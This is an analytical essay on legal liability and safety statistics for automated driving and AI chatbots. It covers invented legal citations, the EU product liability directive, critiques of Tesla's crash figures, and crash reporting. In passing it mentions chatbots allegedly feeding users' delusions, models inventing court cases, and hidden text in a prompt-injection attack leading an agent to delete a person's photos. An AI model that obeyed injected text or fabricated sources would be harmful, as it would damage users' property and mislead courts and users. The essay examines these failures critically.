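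Like Benavides and Angulo, some of the plaintiffs never used the product. One woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. According to her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and an employee restored it the next day. She says she later reported him and that OpenAI promised to act but did nothing. If a court accepts her account, the terms of use will be of little help to OpenAI, since she is not the one who broke them.

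### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for filing citations that a model invented. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By 10 October 2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, listed 2,184 such decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

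Only some of the 2,184 entries are sanctions against lawyers. Of the US decisions, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of those 587 and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some entries record only a warning. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track every fake citation, and filings that nobody challenged are missing.

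Some judges have lost patience with lawyers who don't check AI output. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000. The lawyer had asked the chatbot Claude to correct invented quotations that a clerk had caught in a first draft, then filed the result without reading it. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

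Lawyers are mostly not a moral crumple zone. They have time, access to legal databases and a professional duty to read what they cite, so they control whether an invented case reaches the judge. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that let anyone check citations. It is harder to justify blaming somebody who cannot afford a lawyer and does not know that a chatbot can invent a convincing judgment.

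Legal responsibility can also fall on people who had no control. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he kept filing false ones after the judge objected. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

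National Magazine (2026), which covers the Canadian legal profession, complains that institutional responses have all targeted the people in the system rather than the AI companies, and that none has slowed the problem. It counted seven Canadian decisions on fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Sanctions may have begun to work, models may be inventing fewer cases, or some recent decisions may not have been counted yet. Whatever the cause, fining a lawyer gives the developer only an indirect reason to make its model indicate when it lacks an answer.

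### Liability that ignores disclaimers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and covers software as well as physical goods. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the company was careless.

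Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which is broader than the use the maker approves. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by children or by a machine user who loses concentration. The preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person.

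For accepted failures, the rules on what was known about a defect may matter most. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A maker that has described the weakness in a system card can hardly use that defence. Developers who responded by publishing less about their models' faults would gain little, because the test concerns the general state of knowledge. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it refuses.

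The directive reduces a company's liability for the injured person's own fault, but not for the acts of a third party. A bystander in Benavides' position could therefore recover the full damages from a maker whose product was defective, and the maker could then try to recover part from the driver. The same rule covers an attacker who uses prompt injection. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm:

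| Example | Type of harm covered? | Effect of someone else's conduct or the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits a bystander while its driver looks at a phone | Yes | Driver's fault does not reduce the maker's liability to the bystander |
| Chatbot contributes to a user's recognised psychiatric illness | Yes | User's own fault may reduce it |
| Hidden text makes an agent delete someone's family photos | Yes | Attacker's act does not reduce it |
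| The same attack deletes a company's records | No | Not relevant |
| Court fines a lawyer over invented citations | No | Not relevant |

Even in the covered cases, the claimant would need a court to find a defect and a causal link. The exclusions matter for AI because much of its use is at work and many of its errors cost money without hurting anyone. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win other claims over harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

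National laws are also late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its version by June 2026, and about a third of member states had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially updated, which will keep many existing cars outside the new rules for years. AI models should come under the new rules quickly, since developers replace them every few months.

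British law may also come to treat software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed this in October 2026. Its final report is due in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

US courts are still deciding whether an AI system is a product, which matters because product liability does not traditionally cover services or ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with claims over the death of her son against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

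The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Congress does not appear to have passed it. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault. A Florida bill would instead have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

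### Choice, causation and deterrence

A manufacturers' trade association objects that the Benavides verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour, according to Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. A law that ignored users' choices would be unfair to companies and to careful customers, who would pay for the careless ones through higher prices. But a law can disregard a disclaimer and still take the user's conduct into account. The Miami jury placed most of the blame on the driver, and the EU directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. A disclaimer should carry little weight when the company expected people to ignore it.

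Causation is a more serious difficulty for AI. After a crash, investigators can work out a car's speed and whether anyone braked. In a case like Raine's, the complete conversation may survive, which is better evidence of what the product did than most crashes leave, but it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The EU directive lets a court presume a causal link, which the company can rebut, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a link is likely. That is a sensible compromise for a claim about how a model works, but it will help less with the cause of a suicide, where the uncertainty is mostly about the person.

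The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue that the $243 million Tesla verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake, and either could be right, depending on the figures.

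Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $60 million and prevent $150 million of harm. If the company pays for none of the harm, it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If it pays for a third, as Tesla did for the compensatory damages, it owes $50 million, which is still less than the safeguard would cost. The safeguard becomes cheaper only if the company expects to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm. Punitive damages can raise the expected payment above that level, although they are hard to predict.

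Now suppose that no safeguard exists, and that a service worth $500 million to its users causes $150 million of harm. If the company earns only $100 million from it and must pay for all the harm, it will withdraw a service that does much more good than damage. The company could raise its prices, but that is hard to do with a free chatbot. Making companies liable only for defects reduces this danger, because a company with a reasonably safe product owes nothing for the remaining harm. Courts would then have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a chatbot to be, usually without a human baseline like the one for driving.

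## Average safety figures and the failures they hide

Carmakers who argue from averages concede that their systems fail in some situations but argue that they do less harm overall than whatever they replace. They compare crashes per mile with the system on to crashes per mile without it, and the result depends heavily on whose driving is used for the second figure. Even a correct average cannot show whether the carmaker should have fixed a particular fault, because it combines the effects of that fault with everything the system does well.

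### Tesla's record and two comparison groups

In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report covering 12 months of driving in North America. It counts major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | How much farther FSD goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 | |
| Tesla driven manually, active safety features on | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
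| Average US driver | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

Tesla advertises the larger ratio, claiming in its launch video for FSD version 15 that the system is "9x safer than a human". Both comparisons use the same FSD record but different groups of human drivers. Teslas that people drive themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking on, already go 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average US driver, so an owner keeps that part of the advantage with FSD switched off.

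Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". It is also the comparison that matters to an owner deciding whether to switch FSD on, because the alternative is driving the same car themselves.

The choice of comparison group can even hide the fact that a system makes a car more dangerous. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when the automation does. The maker can truthfully advertise 10 percent fewer crashes than average, although switching the automation on raises crashes by 12.5 percent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this a risk subsidy, because the automation uses up part of the safety benefit of the braking.

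Tesla's figures don't show a subsidy of this kind, since FSD outperforms manually driven Teslas by three to one, but the two groups differ in ways that could account for much of the gap.

### What the remaining gap contains

Crashes are less frequent per mile on freeways than on other roads, and drivers use automation mostly on freeways. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much this made Autopilot look safer in Tesla's reports from 2018 to early 2021. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. A much larger study of US drivers had found about 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

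For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, and 48.8 with active safety features alone. If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, then

0.93 × *f* + 0.07 × 2.01 × *f* = 23.9,

so *f* is about 22.3. In the larger study, only 28 percent of driving was on freeways. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would have been

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3 ≈ 38.6.

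The same calculation only changes the manual rate from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had nearly that mix. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter falls from 51 percent to 22 percent. Over all 11 quarters, Goodall found that the advantage fell from 43 percent to 10 percent on average, and that Autopilot did worse than manual driving in two of them.

These estimates are rough because Goodall had to assume that Teslas also crash twice as often off freeways, and much of his data on where people use Autopilot came from around Boston. He also studied an older product than FSD. But his results show that the mix of roads alone could have produced most of Autopilot's apparent benefit.

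Tesla now reports highway and other driving separately, which is an improvement. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, used the November 2025 edition of Tesla's report to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features. The result was a ratio of 1.8, while Tesla's comparison with the average driver gave 5.9. Tesla's highway figure for the average driver is an estimate, because the federal data it uses do not separate highways from other roads in a comparable way. Tesla instead applied the highway-to-other ratio from its own manually driven cars to the whole country.

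Tesla owners are also disproportionately between 50 and 70, and drivers in their forties to early seventies crash less often than the youngest and oldest drivers. Goodall calculated that correcting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11 percent. The correction applies whether or not Autopilot is on, so it narrows the gap between Tesla's crash rates and the general public's but provides little evidence about the benefit of the automation. Koopman and Widen misread this figure as an 11 percent rise in crashes when drivers switch the automation on.

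The average Tesla is also newer than the average US vehicle, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8, according to a Reuters (2026) investigation of Tesla's safety claims. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which most carmakers now offer.

Reuters also found that Tesla counted crashes differently for its own cars and for the average driver. For its own cars, it counted crashes that fired an airbag or similar device, but for the average driver it used federal estimates of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to fire an airbag, so the average driver appeared to crash more often. The federal data included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have compared like with like. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, did this for Reuters, Tesla's claim of ten times fewer crashes for cars using Autopilot or FSD fell to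 about three times. He warned that even three was too high because of the other flaws.

Tesla says it uses tow-away crashes because they are closest in severity to the collisions it tracks, while most crashes in the broader federal sample only damage property. It also notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which makes the average driver look safer. That bias works against Tesla, although drivers are less likely to hide a crash that needs a tow truck. Neither point explains why Tesla did not use the airbag data.

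If Benedetti's correction applied equally to the October 2026 figures, the average driver would go about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, roughly as far as a Tesla driven manually. This is only a rough comparison, because the correction came from older figures and Tesla counts some crashes that fire only a seat-belt tensioner. It suggests that how a crash is defined could explain most of the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

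### Takeovers and missing crashes

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes if a system was on in the previous 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel seven seconds before the car hits it, Tesla's method counts the crash as manual driving. This lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate it is compared with. A 30-second window would instead attribute to FSD some crashes that drivers alone caused. Tesla could publish results for both windows to show how much the choice matters.

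Drivers also decide when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather, its miles will be easier than the manual miles. Koopman gives the example of FSD turning itself off in sun glare, leaving the driver to deal with the glare. A crash ten seconds later counts against manual driving. This weakness, which NHTSA is investigating, could therefore improve FSD's average.

Safety figures for partially automated cars also depend on the driver's skill. The figure of 6 million miles describes FSD with a person who sometimes corrects it, so it can't show how well FSD would drive alone. This matters when a company uses the figure to promote full autonomy.

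NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed. According to the agency, Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, provided that the car has a phone signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because of the damage to the car. In 2021, only 18 percent of police-reported US crashes included an airbag deployment. Applying the airbag threshold to both groups can still give a fair comparison of severe crashes, but it leaves out most crashes, and a crash that badly injures a cyclist may do little damage to the car.

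The comparison group can also change after publication. In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports, combining driving without Autopilot but with active safety features and driving with neither into one category. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old figures with the new. For the first quarter of 2021, the old crash rates per 100 million miles without Autopilot were 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6, which would imply that almost none of those miles were driven with the features on, even though Tesla's emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive. Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was about half the rate for manual driving with active safety features before the revision, and about a fifth of the combined rate after it.

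In eight of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced, which is impossible for a plain average of the two. Tesla said it had removed duplicate reports and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall considered whether Tesla had classified the features unusually or left some crashes out, and concluded that outsiders could not tell without more information.

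Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the Reuters investigation in a letter to NHTSA that Markey's office (2026) published in June. They asked whether the agency had ever independently checked Tesla's claims. NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require makers to report how many miles their systems drive, so it cannot calculate crash rates from its own data.

### The best evidence for FSD

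Tesla gave European regulators a better comparison than it gives the public. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its request for exemptions from European rules, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on the same class of road. FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 percent fewer on local streets. Manually driven Teslas therefore had between 1.7 and 3.2 times as many major collisions, depending on the road. This comparison avoids the problems of vehicle age and crash definition, and much of the problem of road type.

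In the same document, Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation. It fairly describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD caused the reduction. The reductions are large enough that FSD with an attentive driver may well be safer than manual driving, but nobody outside the company can check how much of the reduction comes from easier conditions, because Tesla keeps the underlying data secret.

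Tesla could test this further with the data it has by matching each stretch of FSD driving with manual driving by similar owners on the same road, at the same hour and in the same weather. If FSD still had the advantage, the argument from averages would be much stronger.

### Waymo's comparisons and their limits

Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so its crash record reflects the system alone. The company works with outside researchers, publishes its results in peer-reviewed journals and compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes, summarises the main results. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. A later study of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest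 reduction in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police recording a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with human drivers in general, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Changing the comparison group cut Tesla's advantage by two thirds but hardly affected Waymo's, which is a good reason to trust Waymo's result more.

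The human benchmark is still not very demanding. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a car that merely matched the average would drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Crash reductions of 80 or 90 percent are probably enough to make a car safer than that person too, but a 10 percent reduction might not be.

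Much of the work comes from Waymo itself. Scanlon, McMurry and three colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, extended the company's earlier benchmarks from surface streets to freeways, where Waymo has since begun carrying passengers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew (2026), argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". He is right that a city-wide benchmark does not compare matched trips. But differences between trips would have to be very large to fully explain a 90 percent reduction, so the evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries where it operates is strong. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are so rare.

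### How many miles it takes to show that a car kills less often

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that an automated car is exactly as dangerous as that. If *r* is the number of deaths per mile, the chance that its fleet covers *n* miles without a death is approximately

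e^(−*rn*).

To be 95 percent confident that the car is safer than this, we need enough miles for a car as dangerous as the average to have only a 5 percent chance of getting through them without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Goodall restates the result as 100 cars driving nonstop for 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Koopman and Widen put the UK rate at about one death per 192 million miles, so a fleet there would need to drive roughly 575 million miles without a death.

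Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Even a perfect record over that distance would not show, at this level of confidence, that its cars kill less often than the average driver. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but Waymo changes it along the way. Koopman and Widen warn that adding up miles across updates is a problem, since an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

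Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so injury rates can be measured sooner. They can predict death rates if the mix of crashes stays similar. However, a system that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally drives into a truck at full speed could have few injuries and still have a high death rate.

The same arithmetic applies to claims of perfect records. Tesla told European regulators that its engineers had driven 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. Manually driven Teslas in North America have a major collision about every 2 million miles. A car with that rate would have a 68 percent chance of covering 793,000 miles without a major collision, so Tesla's record is very weak evidence about major collisions.

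Tesla's customers have driven far enough with FSD for their death rate to be compared with the US average. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the counts for an earlier edition of the safety report, 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada. At the US average rate, there would be roughly 50 deaths over that distance. Tesla does not publish the death count, saying that its cars' automatic reports do not record injuries. Koopman replies that Tesla already has to report deaths to NHTSA and could also use its own insurance records. A count well below 50 would support Tesla's case, although the comparison would still need adjusting for roads, drivers and vehicle age.

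### A better average with a worse hazard

Suppose that somebody solves all of these problems and the average is correct. Here is an invented example, with crashes per billion miles:

| Crashes per billion miles | At emergency scenes | Everywhere else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 1,490 | 1,500 |
| The system as sold | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| The system with the emergency-scene fault fixed | 10 | 600 | 610 |

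The system's maker can truthfully say that it has less than half as many crashes as human drivers, but it hits emergency scenes ten times as often as they do. The maker knows this, perhaps because police officers keep reporting these collisions.

The system leads to 800 fewer crashes than human drivers would have, which is a good reason to have the system but no reason to leave the fault in place. To decide whether to repair the fault, the maker should compare the system as sold with a repaired version. The fault causes 90 crashes that the repair would prevent. The repaired system would still avoid the 890 crashes that the system avoids elsewhere, so the maker cannot use those to justify the 90.

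A repair can cause new problems. If teaching the car to slow down for flashing lights also made it brake needlessly and caused 30 crashes elsewhere, the total would be 640 instead of 610, still fewer than the 700 without the repair. The repair would be worth making as long as it caused fewer than 90 new crashes of similar severity.

The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. In the example, the system protects drivers in general but endangers police officers, firefighters and tow-truck crews, who may never have bought it. Koopman and Widen give a more extreme hypothetical in which deaths fall by half but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that trade. They note that the law does not excuse individuals in this way either, since a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

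Regulators also mostly address faults one at a time. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA usually seeks a recall over a specific dangerous behaviour and does not ask whether the car is safer overall than the average driver. In its Autopilot investigation, the agency based its defect finding on a pattern of avoidable frontal collisions rather than a simple comparison of crash counts.

No driver-assistance system will be safer than human drivers in every situation. If analysts divide crashes into 100 categories, a system will look worse than human drivers in some through chance alone, and will be slightly worse in others in ways that nobody can sensibly fix. Requiring an improvement in every category would keep out any new technology. This argument is weaker when the maker knows about a recurring fault that engineers could reduce at a reasonable cost. If a system has a hundred crashes where human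 drivers would have ten, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Finding such a fault requires crash counts by type and the miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't reveal crash rates. In the invented example, emergency scenes make up 0.7 percent of human drivers' crashes and 1.6 percent of the repaired system's. The repaired system hits emergency scenes exactly as often as people do, but they make up more than twice the share of its crashes because its other crashes are rarer. Tesla publishes neither the rates by crash type nor the mix.

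Crash figures also miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Nine people who used to label FSD video for Tesla spoke to Reuters, and some described cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, failing to stop for school buses, and nearly hitting children. Reuters had not seen the videos, and the workers saw only the clips that Tesla assigned to them, so their accounts cannot show how often this happens. They suggest that Tesla could count these failures, since its staff were already sorting them.

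### Averages for AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI also report averages, and some of these averages hide known failures in the same way. A benchmark score usually gives every question equal weight. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about drug doses. The old model gets 900 right, including 19 on doses. The new one gets 920 right, including 14 on doses. The score has risen by two percentage points, but dosing errors have gone from one to six. A hospital would want to know about the extra dosing errors, and the overall score doesn't show them.

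A refusal rate measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A model that refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in a test could be refusing none in a category that makes up 1 percent of them. Developers often report each category separately, which can reveal such a failure if the categories are narrow enough. A model may refuse reliably in English but not in a language the testers left out.

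Attack success rates are the least suited to averaging, because attackers do not pick attacks at random. If 998 of 1,000 attacks fail, anyone who learns which two work can use them repeatedly, and anyone who doesn't know can keep guessing. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21 percent of attacks. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 3 percent in 15 attempts and about 88 percent in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and a model may resist one kind of attack every time. The success rate of the best attack that testers can find in a stated number of attempts is therefore more useful than the average over all attacks.

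Scale makes a low rate harder to interpret. Take a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, in a chatbot with 1.2 billion users who each have one conversation a week. That is

1,200,000,000 / 100,000 = 12,000 failures a week,

or more than 600,000 a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on the failure. Getting the release date of a film wrong 12,000 times does almost no harm, but encouraging 12,000 people to hurt themselves would be a catastrophe.

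The failures may also be concentrated among a few users. Suppose one conversation in 1,000, or 1.2 million a week, involves somebody in a mental health crisis, and all 12,000 failures happen in those conversations. The failure rate for those people is 1 in 100, even though the developer could accurately report an overall rate of 1 in 100,000.

Developers can at least measure a rate this low before release, because they can test at a scale that carmakers cannot. By the RAND formula, they would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure to show that the failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations. The test is only informative if the simulated conversations resemble real ones, and it should include a large number from the group at risk, because a random sample of 300,000 would contain only about 300 people in crisis.

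### The cost of withholding a safer system

The best argument for relying on averages is that people also die when a system with a net benefit is held back. If the maker in the invented example withdrew its system until engineers had repaired it, human drivers would have 800 more crashes per billion miles in the meantime. The people hurt in those crashes would not know that the system could have saved them, whereas the public would hear about the police officer it hit, so a regulator who responds only to visible victims will tend to be too cautious.

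In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect automated cars. Koopman and Widen say the report popularised the idea that being 10 percent better than human drivers should be enough. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 36,096 people died on US roads in 2019, so a system that drove every mile with 10 percent fewer deaths would save about 3,600 lives a year. The same paper finds that the US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so waiting for ordinary cars and drivers to improve does not look like a promising alternative.

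Koopman and Widen object that companies invoke future safety gains while exposing people on the road today to a system whose benefit nobody has measured. The objection is strong against a company with a poor safety comparison, but weaker against Waymo, whose reduction in injuries is well supported. Companies that make this defence must also compare their system with what drivers would otherwise use. Without FSD, Tesla owners would drive the same cars with emergency braking on, so the safety lost by withholding it depends on the disputed ratio of 3.0 or less, not the advertised 9.1.

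A real safety benefit is a good argument against withdrawing the whole system, but makers seldom have to choose between withdrawing it and doing nothing. In the example, the maker could keep the system running and hand control back to the driver at emergency scenes. If drivers then did as well there as people normally do, crashes would fall to 610, the same as after a full repair. The handover would have to come early enough for the driver to respond, and if the car's cameras were the problem, it would need another source of warning, perhaps a police broadcast.

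A chatbot developer could do something similar for people in crisis, by passing their conversations to a more cautious model or offering a human helpline, while leaving the other 999 in 1,000 conversations unchanged. The software would still have to recognise the conversations with people in crisis, and some of those people will not say that they are.

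## Incident reports and independent investigation

Until June 2021, no US rule required a company to tell NHTSA that a driver-assistance system had been on when a car crashed. The agency learned of such crashes from news reports, complaints and voluntary company reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) then made reporting compulsory. Developers of AI models have recently acquired similar duties, but they still mostly investigate serious incidents themselves.

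### Reporting crashes to NHTSA

The order applies to the companies on an attached list, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, suppliers such as Bosch, and firms that operate driverless vehicles. NHTSA has amended it three times. Under the version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of these things happened:

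- somebody died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a car
- an airbag went off
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved a car with Level 3 automation or above

Companies report less serious crashes of these more automated cars monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They cannot wait to confirm the facts, because the reporting period can begin with a news story or a lawsuit. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

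The 2025 version relaxed some duties, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. Companies now have more than one day to file a first report on a serious crash. They also no longer have to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to hospital and no airbag went off. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since nobody knows much about a crash after one day. Losing the tow-away reports matters more, because they would have helped outsiders correct Tesla's comparison of its own airbag crashes with other drivers' tow-away crashes.

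The investigation of FSD in poor visibility began with four reports made under the order. Each described a crash that could have passed for an ordinary accident in bad light, but together they pointed to a common cause.

### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. An outsider would need these items to tell whether a known weakness had caused another crash. NHTSA still sees them, and it tells companies to withhold only the words that qualify as confidential. But Tesla withheld the narratives of the two fatal freeway stops in October 2025.

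Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting because Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. These delays matter because investigators may need several reports to see a pattern, and by the time the last one arrives, the owner of the first car may have scrapped it.

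NHTSA says that companies have misreported Level 2 systems as more automated ones, and the reverse, and that it is working with them on corrections. Companies have to report a crash only once they learn of it, so a maker whose cars send back little data has less to report than one whose cars send back a lot. The order therefore does not reward companies for finding out what their products do.

In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced a bill to fill the gap in mileage data by requiring companies to report miles travelled and unplanned stops. As announced, the bill covers autonomous vehicles, so it may not apply to partial automation, where crash rates are most disputed.

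The 2025 version of the order runs for three years, and NHTSA has said it plans to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the order and calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

### How the NTSB investigates

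The NTSB investigates individual crashes in far more depth than a report form allows. Its investigation of the Williston crash took 16 months. The agency usually needs technical help from the companies involved, so it gives "party" status to organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the carmaker or the road authority. Parties help to collect evidence, see each other's findings and may propose conclusions, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, normally at a public meeting. The agency also publishes much of the underlying evidence.

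A party to an NTSB investigation must not release information about it on its own. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the Mountain View investigation for publishing its own account of the crash before the work was finished. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The NTSB kept access to the evidence because it can subpoena a company's records, but it has no power to make a company change its product.

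This division has advantages. A company that helps the NTSB does not face a fine or a recall order from the same people, and the NTSB has no rules of its own to defend, so it can find fault with a regulator that would be unlikely to fault itself. In January 2026, the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a midair collision near Washington that had killed 67 people a year earlier, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and had failed to act on recommendations to move the helicopters.

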